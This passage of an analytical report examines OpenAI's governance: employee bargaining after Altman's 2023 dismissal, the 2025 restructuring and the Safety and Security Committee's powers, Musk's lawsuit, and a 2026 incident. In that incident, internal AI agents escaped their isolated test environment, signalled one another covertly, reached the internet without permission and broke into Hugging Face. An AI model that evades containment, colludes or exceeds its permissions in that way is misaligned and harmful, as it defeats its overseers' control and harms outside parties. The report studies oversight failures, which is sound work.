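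She tells the directors that she will leave unless Altman returns. If they refuse, she can no longer get the $2 million, and she will stay, because staying is worth $0.5 million to her and leaving only $0.3 million. Her threat is not credible, however much she wants Altman back, and directors who understand her position can ignore it.

Then Microsoft offers her a job worth $1.5 million. If the directors refuse now, she will leave, because staying would be worth only $0.5 million to her. Her threat has become credible even though neither her opinion of Altman nor the value of her shares has changed. She would still prefer his return to OpenAI, which is worth $2 million to her, so she signs a letter before resigning.

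| Her situation if the directors refuse | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outside job | $0.5 million | $0.3 million | No |
| Microsoft's offer | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Ordinary outside job, but all her colleagues leave | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | Yes |

She doesn't have to be sure that Microsoft will keep its word. If she thinks it will with probability *p*, and that she will otherwise end up in an ordinary job, leaving is worth 1.5*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) million dollars. That is more than $0.5 million whenever *p* is above one in six.

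The last row of the table shows that a threat to quit can be credible from a whole workforce even if it would be empty from one employee. Suppose the value of an employee's shares falls steadily as colleagues leave, from $0.5 million if nobody goes to $0.1 million if everybody does. When half have gone, the shares are worth $0.3 million, the same as the outside job. If she expects more than half to leave, she should leave too, even without Microsoft's offer, but if she expects most to stay, she should stay. Microsoft's offer made leaving the better choice whatever her colleagues did.

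To keep her, the directors would have had to make staying worth more than $1.5 million, an increase of over $1 million. For 770 employees like her, that comes to more than $770 million. The planned share sale was roughly that large, but the buyers were investors who wanted Altman back. Real employees may also have been able to keep some of their shares when they left, which would have made leaving more attractive than in the example.

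### Why a near-unanimous letter need not show near-unanimous opinion

An employee gives up less by signing a letter than by resigning, and the risk of signing falls as more people sign. Suppose the directors had won and their new chief executive had wanted to make an example of the signatories, but could spare only 20 people. With 40 signatures, each signatory would have had a one-in-two chance of dismissal. With 700, the chance would have been about 3 per cent. The risk of not signing also grows, because if Altman returned, he could more easily notice who hadn't signed when there were 70 such people than when there were 730.

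A second invented case shows how many signatures this effect can add to a letter. In a company of 100 people, 30 will sign regardless of what others do. Another 40 will sign once they see at least 25 names, 25 more will sign once they see at least 60, and 5 will never sign. The first 30 names bring in the 40, and the resulting 70 bring in the 25. The letter ends with 95 signatures, although only 30 people would have signed it alone. If 10 of the original 30 had instead waited until they saw 25 names, the letter would have stopped at 20.

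The signatures of about 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff are therefore compatible with very different levels of private support for the letter. Dozens of employees had announced their resignations before it became public, which suggests that the committed group was not tiny. But the signatories included Murati, who had supplied much of the case against Altman, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him. A secret ballot would have been better evidence of what employees thought.

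### The argument that companies cannot govern themselves

In May 2024, two of the directors who had lost their seats drew a general lesson from the episode. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Profit incentives press on every private company at the frontier of AI, and nobody can assume that they will always match the public good.
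2. If any company could have governed itself safely under that pressure, it was OpenAI, whose nonprofit had a public mission and kept control of the business.
3. OpenAI's structure did not work.
4. So self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives.
5. So governments must begin building effective regulation now.

The first premise is the least controversial. The argument depends most on the second, that OpenAI was the best case, because that is the reason to expect other companies to do no better. But OpenAI was the best case only in its stated purpose and its directors' legal power. Its board had no source of information independent of the chief executive, no rule about releases and three empty seats. OpenAI had also given its staff and its main supplier large stakes in profit. A company without these weaknesses would be a better test.

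The third premise is true in that the directors could not make their decision last, but people dispute whether profit incentives were the cause. The fifth statement follows from the fourth only if governments would resist the same pressures better. Others had already reached a similar conclusion. Days after the settlement, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) wrote in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that a society that wants to slow the spread of AI will have to do it through government regulation.

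Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied in *The Economist*, rejecting the former directors' claims about events at OpenAI. They relied on the WilmerHale review and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Their reply addressed Altman's conduct but not the argument about incentives.

By November 2026, Toner still stood by the dismissal. Infobae reported that when she was asked on the podcast *Decoder* whether she would do it again, she said of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She also said that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and called for different structures with more people and more perspectives. This argument is broader in one respect than the one she and McCauley made in 2024, when they objected to companies policing themselves, because it would also apply to a regulator that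 relied on one honest official.

### Objections to the argument

Achiam wrote in 2024 that the directors meant well but made the wrong choice, and that even if firing Altman had been right, they owed employees and other stakeholders a clear and convincing explanation. On this view, the board lost because it was badly prepared, and a better-prepared board might have won. Achiam holds a large stake in OpenAI, but people on both sides of the dispute share his criticism.

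The directors gave their reasons privately to Murati, who was not persuaded, and Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them. A public explanation could not have changed the value of anyone's shares, but it did not have to convince most of the staff to stop the letter from spreading. In the example company of 100 people, the letter reaches 95 signatures if 30 people sign unconditionally and stops at 20 if 10 of them hesitate. Two or three checked examples of false statements, published on the first day, might have caused that much hesitation, though nobody can know. Microsoft's offer would still have been available to those who wanted to leave. The objection shows that profit incentives alone may not have been enough to defeat the board.

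A different objection is that the employees were right to resist. Four directors had made a decision that affected hundreds of employees and millions of users without explaining it to any of them. City Journal, in a hostile account, argued that serving "humanity" meant serving no one in particular and left the directors with only their own moral hunches to follow. On a Chicago Booth podcast, Luigi Zingales described the episode as a workers' revolt, since Altman had invested no capital and the workers around him decided who should lead them. His co-host, the journalist Bethany McLean, doubted that people expecting a large cash payment were workers in Marx's sense.

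McLean's point matters more for safety than for Marxism. Staff resistance can be a useful check on a mistaken board. But the employee in the bargaining example makes the same threat whether or not the complaints against Altman are true, because their truth doesn't affect her payoffs. Resistance like hers would stop a board that was right about a safety problem as readily as one that was wrong.

One case also cannot establish a general rule. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points to firms owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe. Researchers have found that these firms do relatively well financially, and that keeping the foundation's directors somewhat separate from the managers helps stop profit from displacing the mission. They show that a mission-led owner can control a business for a long time, but most of them do not depend on a few hundred people whom a richer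 competitor would hire the same day. The causes in OpenAI's case (scarce staff paid in stock, a supplier of computing power that is also an investor, and rivals who are hiring) also exist at other AI companies, so the case is stronger evidence about them than about companies in general.

If the payoffs were the problem, a company could try to change them. One proposal in the same chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over three years, and fewer if it does not. Another is to sell bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps to its social purpose, and to use the money to pay staff in cash. But whoever measures safety would have great influence over pay, some harms might appear only after the three years, and few investors may want the bonds.

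### A board prepared to let the company fail

A threat to destroy a company works only on people who want to save it. Toner had reportedly told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. If all the directors had held that view, and everyone had known it, the employees' letter threatening to quit would not have put pressure on the board.

Whether the directors would also have kept the staff depends on what other jobs employees could take. Without Microsoft's offer, the directors' firmness would have been enough to keep the employee in the example. Once she saw that they would not give in, she would have chosen $0.5 million for staying over $0.3 million for leaving. With the offer, she would have left for $1.5 million however firm they were, and the directors would have kept their authority over a company that had lost its researchers.

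Moving OpenAI's staff to Microsoft would probably not have made AI safer. The same people would have continued similar work with Microsoft's computers and a licence to OpenAI's existing technology. Microsoft's directors answer to stockholders, and its offer is not known to have included OpenAI's Charter, the cap on investors' returns or a nonprofit's power to dismiss the chief executive. The move might have delayed the next models by some months, and some employees would have gone elsewhere. Google DeepMind was already receiving more applications and the AI company Cohere was trying to recruit OpenAI's staff, so dispersal would have weakened the leading developer and strengthened several of its competitors.

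The case for letting the company fail is stronger if the mission does not require a leading AI company. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that large amounts of computing power were necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", The Mendocino Voice reported. A small nonprofit that studied safety and published its findings could have survived without Microsoft. But OpenAI's Charter stated that the organisation had to stay at the cutting edge to be effective, and the directors had a duty to the charity that had adopted it.

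If the board had held firm, its example might have had some value, since employees at other companies would have learned that a threat to quit can fail. But if OpenAI had then collapsed, other developers would have found it harder to raise money while giving a nonprofit board the power to dismiss their chief executive. Even without a collapse, OpenAI's backers decided after the crisis that they would not fund a company that could "self-destruct" so easily, according to the journalist Keach Hagey, quoted in City Journal.

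## The Safety and Security Committee and the 2025 restructuring

After Altman's return, OpenAI rebuilt its safety controller in stages. It elected new directors, gave a committee of them authority over safety, and then turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) on terms that two state attorneys general had negotiated. The nonprofit ended up with more precisely defined power over releases than the board that dismissed Altman had, but less power over almost everything else.

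### New directors and a new committee

In March 2024, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo elected three more directors and brought Altman back onto the board. The new directors were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. None of them was a specialist in AI safety.

The board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, so the chief executive sat on the committee that would review his own company's safety work. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined the board that June. *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board* (Peters), which reported his appointment, described the committee as a safety team led by Altman. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie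 Mellon University, joined the board in August.

In September 2024, the board made Kolter the committee's chair, and Altman left it. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. No published document had given that specific power to the directors who dismissed Altman. The board set out the committee's authority in a written consent of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The Verge compared the committee with Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that can overrule some of Meta's content decisions, but noted that none of the Oversight Board's members is also a Meta director. All four members of OpenAI's committee were OpenAI directors, so it was independent of management but not of the board.

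### The plan to end nonprofit control

By then OpenAI wanted a different corporate structure. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that OpenAI's nonprofit status had made it hard to raise capital and pay employees in equity. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a PBC run the business while the nonprofit hired its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a minority stockholder with no special powers, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The announcement gave the nonprofit no role in safety.

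Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review in October 2024. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Campaigners pressed both to go further. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to hand its assets to an independent charity, as Blue Cross of California did in the 1990s when it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

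On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Taylor also acknowledged that OpenAI had changed the plan in discussion with the two states. But OpenAI did not concede that the first plan was unlawful. In a letter to Bonta ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was complying fully with its legal obligations and that many of its critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

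OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court.

### The public benefit corporation

The directors of a Delaware PBC, unlike those of an ordinary company, must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Because the law does not rank these interests, directors are fairly safe from lawsuits whether they give up profit for the public benefit or give up very little. Not For Private Gain points out that only stockholders can sue over a PBC's neglect of its stated purpose, and they have the least reason to complain if it favours profit.

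OpenAI Group PBC, the company that now runs the business, has the same mission as the nonprofit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received 27 per cent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and from the terms OpenAI accepted from the two attorneys general, because its stake alone would give it little control.

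### The powers in the agreements

The fullest published text is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's list of commitments is nearly the same.

As long as the nonprofit keeps its Class N shares, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors, and the board can also remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, or create other shares that vote on directors.

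The other stockholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than one-third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent against, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour. Microsoft holds more than a third of those shares, so the vote would fail without its support. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so investors can use this power to remove a director they dislike but not to take over the board.

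The certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's PBC requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. If two more months of testing would cost the company $1 billion in revenue, directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that loss against the benefit of the tests, but OpenAI's directors must ignore it. An executive could still cite the Charter and argue that the delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful rival take the lead. The rule therefore excludes arguments about profit but not arguments about competition, and in practice the two often support the same decision.

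The Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the capability levels at which the company must have certain safeguards in place. The framework lets executives release a model that falls below those levels, but the committee can still refuse. This power matters when tests miss a danger or no threshold covers it.

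The PBC must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. This right is stronger than a power to halt, because the company has to wait until the committee agrees, whereas a committee that can only halt a release has to find out about it in time. An approval right would have helped the 2023 directors much more, since they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The contract is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need advance approval.

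The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives the information that the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about the safety and security of AI. This stops the chief executive from informing some directors and not others. But the chair has a right only to what reaches the PBC's board, so executives who keep an incident from that board can also keep it from him without breaking this rule.

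**Support from the company.** The nonprofit can check the information in the board papers by asking for staff, research and models, which the PBC must supply free of charge as far as the nonprofit reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this right to have engineers repeat a test whose result it doubted, but those engineers would still be company employees who own shares in it and answer to its managers.

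The committee's chair may not be a director of the PBC, and within a year of the restructuring at least one other nonprofit director must also serve only the nonprofit. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, with a role as a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI and later worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He and Kolter, the committee's chair, appear to meet the requirement for two directors who serve only the nonprofit.

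Under OpenAI's agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta, his office can meet members of the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior PBC staff every quarter. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a weakening of its Class N rights or a move out of California. It must also tell him in advance of any material change to the committee's authority. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

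### The 2023 and 2025 arrangements compared

| Condition | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The mission and the Charter; no published rule about releases | The same mission, the only permitted consideration on safety and security; written risk thresholds |
| Action | Directors could dismiss the chief executive and, in law, order anything else | The committee can require safety measures and halt releases; the nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors, who oversee the chief executive |
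| Observability | Mostly what Altman told the directors | The chair attends the PBC's meetings and receives its papers; the nonprofit can ask for staff, research and models |
| Model | An AI policy researcher, and a chief scientist who worked under Altman | A machine-learning professor as chair and, since September 2026, a safety researcher; no known staff of their own |
| Holding a decision | Employees and Microsoft reversed the dismissal in five days | State officials can enforce the agreements in court; employees and investors can still leave or withhold money |

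The narrower actuator, the power to delay or halt a model, is the largest gain because it also makes a decision more likely to stand. The employee in the earlier example had shares worth $2 million and an offer from Microsoft worth $1.5 million. If a two-month delay to one model cut the value of her shares by 2 per cent, she would lose $40,000 but still be better off staying, so the directors could ignore a threat to leave. Her threat would become credible only if the committee's decisions cost her more than a quarter of the value of her shares. An indefinite halt to the company's main model might do that, and the committee would then face the same problem as the directors in 2023.

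The other gains are rights to information and oversight of the board by a state official with specific terms to enforce. The attorneys general already had authority over the charity in 2023, but they had no regular meetings with its directors and no agreed list of duties to check. Even so, they are better placed to supervise OpenAI's corporate transactions than its safety decisions. The nonprofit must pay for experts to help Bonta review changes that require 21 days' notice, but these do not include model releases or changes to the nonprofit's own directors. If employees and investors forced out the committee's members as they forced out Toner and McCauley, the California agreement would not require anyone to warn Bonta first. Delaware secured advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover such a case.

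OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns, above which all returns were to go to the nonprofit. In exchange, the nonprofit received its 26 per cent stake and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not published the full set of caps or the size of the warrant, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exchange was fair, although Jennings's financial adviser did examine the terms.

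Removing the cap probably mattered more in 2025 than it would have in 2023, when investors' returns were far below it. Microsoft's 27 per cent stake was worth about $135 billion at the restructuring, and the reported cap on returns from its first investment was $100 billion. Its later investments had their own caps, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the cap was starting to limit returns when OpenAI removed it. The warrant may add to the pressure. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it could lead the nonprofit to favour speed and bias the committee's decisions about releases. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion.

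The second loss is that most of the nonprofit's directors no longer serve the charity alone. In 2023, OpenAI had a single board, whose members owed their duties only to the charity. It now has two, and nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the board of the PBC, where they must weigh stockholders' interests in everything outside safety and security. The PBC's directors now make decisions on lobbying and prices. The nonprofit has also lost its special role over AGI. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, which left OpenAI free not to commercialise it, but it no longer does.

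### Objections and replies

Critics object most often to the overlap between the boards. "There’s a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of Eyes on OpenAI, told CalMatters. The power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors means little if it is held mostly by those same directors. Not For Private Gain adds that if their first loyalty is to the PBC, the nonprofit's special shares would mainly protect them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. A report by Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the ten directors then on the nonprofit's board as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a large customer. The campaign opposed the restructuring from the start, but the business interests it lists are easy to check.

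The attorneys general allowed the two boards to overlap, subject to conditions. Directors who serve on both must take annual training in their different duties, and a majority of the PBC's directors must be independent. Both conditions rely heavily on the company, since the PBC's chief compliance officer gives the training alongside outside lawyers, and the PBC's board decides who counts as independent. The mission-only rule addresses the overlap better because it gives directors the same duty on safety in both roles. The overlap also has an advantage, since directors on the PBC's board see its papers.

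The committee is only slightly less exposed than the full board. If all its 2024 members remain, it now has five, and Kolter and Christiano would need one of the three who also serve the PBC to form a majority.

The scope of "safety and security" is a harder problem, because the mission-only rule and the committee's approval right both depend on it. The California agreement includes the committee's own actions and decisions, which is nearly circular because the committee's job is to deal with safety. The reference to "model development and deployment" suggests that training and internal testing count as well as release. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon, and regrets that the mission-only rule does not clearly extend to lobbying. A broad term is useful because it leaves room for dangers nobody has thought of. But whoever settles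 a doubtful case decides whether stockholders' interests count, and no published text gives the committee the final say.

Outsiders cannot resolve the doubt by reading the documents, because OpenAI has not published the 2024 written consent that sets out the committee's authority, the contract containing its approval right, or the agreement on support from the company. The attorneys general can argue that they do not need publication to do their job, since OpenAI had to give Bonta the contract on the approval right and must give him any material amendment. Still, secrecy weakens the committee in a dispute. If the committee halted a release under an unpublished contract, it could not show the staff the rule it was enforcing. The 2023 directors had the same difficulty.

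Some critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers at all. Weissman, of Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence to work well. At the 2026 trial, Taylor gave the critics some evidence by calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the committee.

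OpenAI did not answer CalMatters' questions about safeguards for the nonprofit's independence, though Taylor publicly praised the new structure. The attorneys general say they will enforce it. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said her office was not shy about going to court. There is also some evidence against Weissman's claim. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that the other members took the issue seriously, but thought outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that they can verify. The nonprofit's appointment of someone with these views is a better sign than anything in its public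 statements.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk went to court to undo the structure altogether. He had donated $38 million to OpenAI, and he sued in a California state court in February 2024, then brought a new case in federal court that August. He accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity" by creating a for-profit affiliate. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no conditions and that the company needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

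The October 2025 agreements did not stop Musk's lawsuit. His lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025).

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late because any harm to him had happened before the legal cut-off dates. For the three counts, these were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI had created its capped-profit company in 2019, well before any of these dates. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and said that substantial evidence supported it.

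Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI appealed to the same court that summer in a separate case about trade secrets.

The jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity's assets, whether Musk's donations had created a trust that he could enforce, or whether the capped-profit company had been lawful. The court also did not rule on whether the nonprofit really controls the PBC. The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, so those questions remain open for them. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights if it had not.

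## How the committee has used its powers

Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, gave the most detailed public account of its work when he testified in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, it had also asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and those requests had also delayed models. Kolter testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

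### Two requests to delay a model

Kolter spoke under oath about decisions he had taken part in, so his testimony is good evidence that the committee can delay a release. The delays caused by questions may be more informative than the formal requests, because they imply that at least some models wait for the committee to finish its review.

Little else about the requests is public, including which models the committee asked to delay, for how long, and what worried it. The committee could already delay releases from September 2024, so both requests may have come before the restructuring of October 2025. If they did, they are not evidence of how the new arrangement works.

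In July 2025, before the restructuring, OpenAI announced that it was indefinitely postponing an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Altman said the team needed more time for safety tests, especially in "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). This delay could be one of the committee's two requests, but it could equally have been the executives' own decision, because Altman announced it without mentioning the committee.

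Kolter described the committee making requests, although it can also require a halt. The company agreed each time. Executives may have agreed because they accept the committee's judgement, or because it has asked only for short delays that mattered little to the company. Either way, we don't know whether they would comply with a decision they opposed.

The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff for information. Kolter testified in court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). They work in separate teams for safeguards, the Preparedness Framework, alignment and the rules for model behaviour. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. Part-time members without staff of their own can ask about a model that OpenAI brings to them for review, but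 they are less likely to ask about a problem nobody has mentioned.

### Ten weeks of warning signs

In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated test environment, cooperated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach is a test of the feedback that reaches the committee, because OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 and its first disclosure.

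| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI is known to have noticed | Evidence that the committee knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents began leaving messages for one another | Nobody at the time | None |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw some of this activity | None |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raised an alarm | On-call staff, who traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that stopping the test was not required | None |
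| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and responders found that it had been under the agents' control | Incident responders, who took the service offline | None |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests | OpenAI has not named who approved this | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at the time | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer | Staff who knew of the breach but not its cause | None |
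| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach, stop the tests and inform Hugging Face | Responders, then executives | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach | Everyone | OpenAI said it was briefing the committee regularly |

The team that noticed the agents in late May could have raised the matter with more senior staff, but OpenAI has not said whom the team told. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having known in late May. That is fair in the sense that somebody there knew, but there is no sign that anyone with authority over the tests understood what the team had seen.

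The decision of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the breach. On-call staff already knew that the agents were communicating through an improvised message board and using an internal service to move through the network. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. In Leveson and Thomas's terms, they failed to give a control action that was needed for safety. They probably believed the agents' behaviour was strange but contained.

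Eight days later, that knowledge seems to have been lost. OpenAI wrote that on 5 and 6 July, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Responders repaired the weaknesses they had found and the company restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

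OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is accurate only in a narrow sense. The company's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the breach, but the alarm concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems. Responders connected that activity to the breach on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

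### Whether the committee could have known

The committee's briefings are confidential, so someone may have told it even though there is no evidence of this. Not For Private Gain says only that the committee's part in these events is unknown. If the members heard about the alarm in June and let the tests continue, that would be a more serious failure than not having heard. But if the leaders of incident response did not understand what was happening, probably nobody explained it to the committee.

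The information rights that the attorneys general negotiated would probably not have helped, even if they had worked as written. They entitle Kolter, the committee's chair, to what the public benefit corporation's directors receive, and the directors' papers were unlikely to mention a problem that had not reached the heads of incident response.

In the 2023 failure, the directors believed that the chief executive was keeping things from them. In 2026, by contrast, there is no sign that Altman knew of the problem before 19 July, so his candour would have made no difference. A board needs both a chief executive it can believe and a way to learn what junior staff have noticed.

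OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight does make the signals look clearer than they were. A company that runs many tests must get many alarms, and five part-time directors could not examine each one. They could, however, ask for a short list of events that staff must always report to them, such as an agent gaining internet access without permission. This rule would have produced a report in late May, and a director could check whether staff were following it.

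In its report, OpenAI promised new rules that define how severe an event must be before staff escalate it, and who may pause a test or approve its restart. The plan should improve feedback to executives, but it does not name the committee among the people staff must inform.

The independent investigators could not establish who knew what in May and June. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI systems, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself. It is unflattering enough to be believable, but a company investigating its own decisions may not have pursued every question about who was responsible.

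### A danger that came before any release

The model that caused most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's known interventions all concern releases, so it may never conduct a final review of a prototype that isn't proposed for release, however dangerous that prototype is during testing.

The committee's approval right may also cover tests. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests to measure the models' full ability. Not For Private Gain also quotes OpenAI's admission that its monitors of the models' written reasoning "did not run" on these tests. Running such a test without those monitors looks like a decision about safety and security, but whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval depends on the unpublished contract.

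The company's own rules are also weaker for internal work than for releases. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with a California law, SB 53, and with the EU's code of practice for AI developers. According to Not For Private Gain, this framework applies largely to models that outsiders can use, and OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking it. The older Preparedness Framework covers internal models, but the campaign describes no similar penalty for breaking it. The committee's oversight therefore matters most for internal models, where the company faces the least legal risk.

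### Who decided what after the breach

OpenAI made several costly decisions after the breach, but the evidence that the committee took part in them is thin.

| Decision | Who is known to have acted | The committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the research prototype, July | OpenAI's responders and managers | OpenAI briefed it on new security controls |
| Investigate the breach, July–August | OpenAI, with outside advisers | Oversight, according to OpenAI |
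| Slow the development of Astra, August | OpenAI, under its Preparedness Framework | None known |
| Pause training for two weeks, August | OpenAI | None known |
| Release GPT-6 Astra, early September | OpenAI | It reportedly has the final say; no record of a decision |
| Pause training of the latest models, late September | OpenAI | None known |
| Shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | OpenAI | None known |

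The committee has its clearest role in the investigation. A spokesperson said on 24 July that the company was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", as quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI (2026) promised in an update to go over the completed review with the committee and with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of safety leaders. The technical report mentions the committee only in one paragraph near the end, which describes its general duty of oversight but not what the members asked for or whether they changed anything. If the members were overseeing the investigation, they could have objected to the narrow range of dates that OpenAI set for METR and Redwood, but it is not known whether they did.

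On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the then-unreleased model Astra. It would slow development until it had suitable safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework requires, and it told the White House of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later it disclosed the two-week pause in training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company estimated its new controls would need about 20 per cent more computing for some parts of training. OpenAI denied that the controls were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach alone.

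These decisions show that OpenAI would accept some commercial cost for safety, but they are weak evidence of the committee's influence. Executives may have been cautious on their own, or they may have expected the committee to use its veto if they were not, and outsiders cannot tell which.

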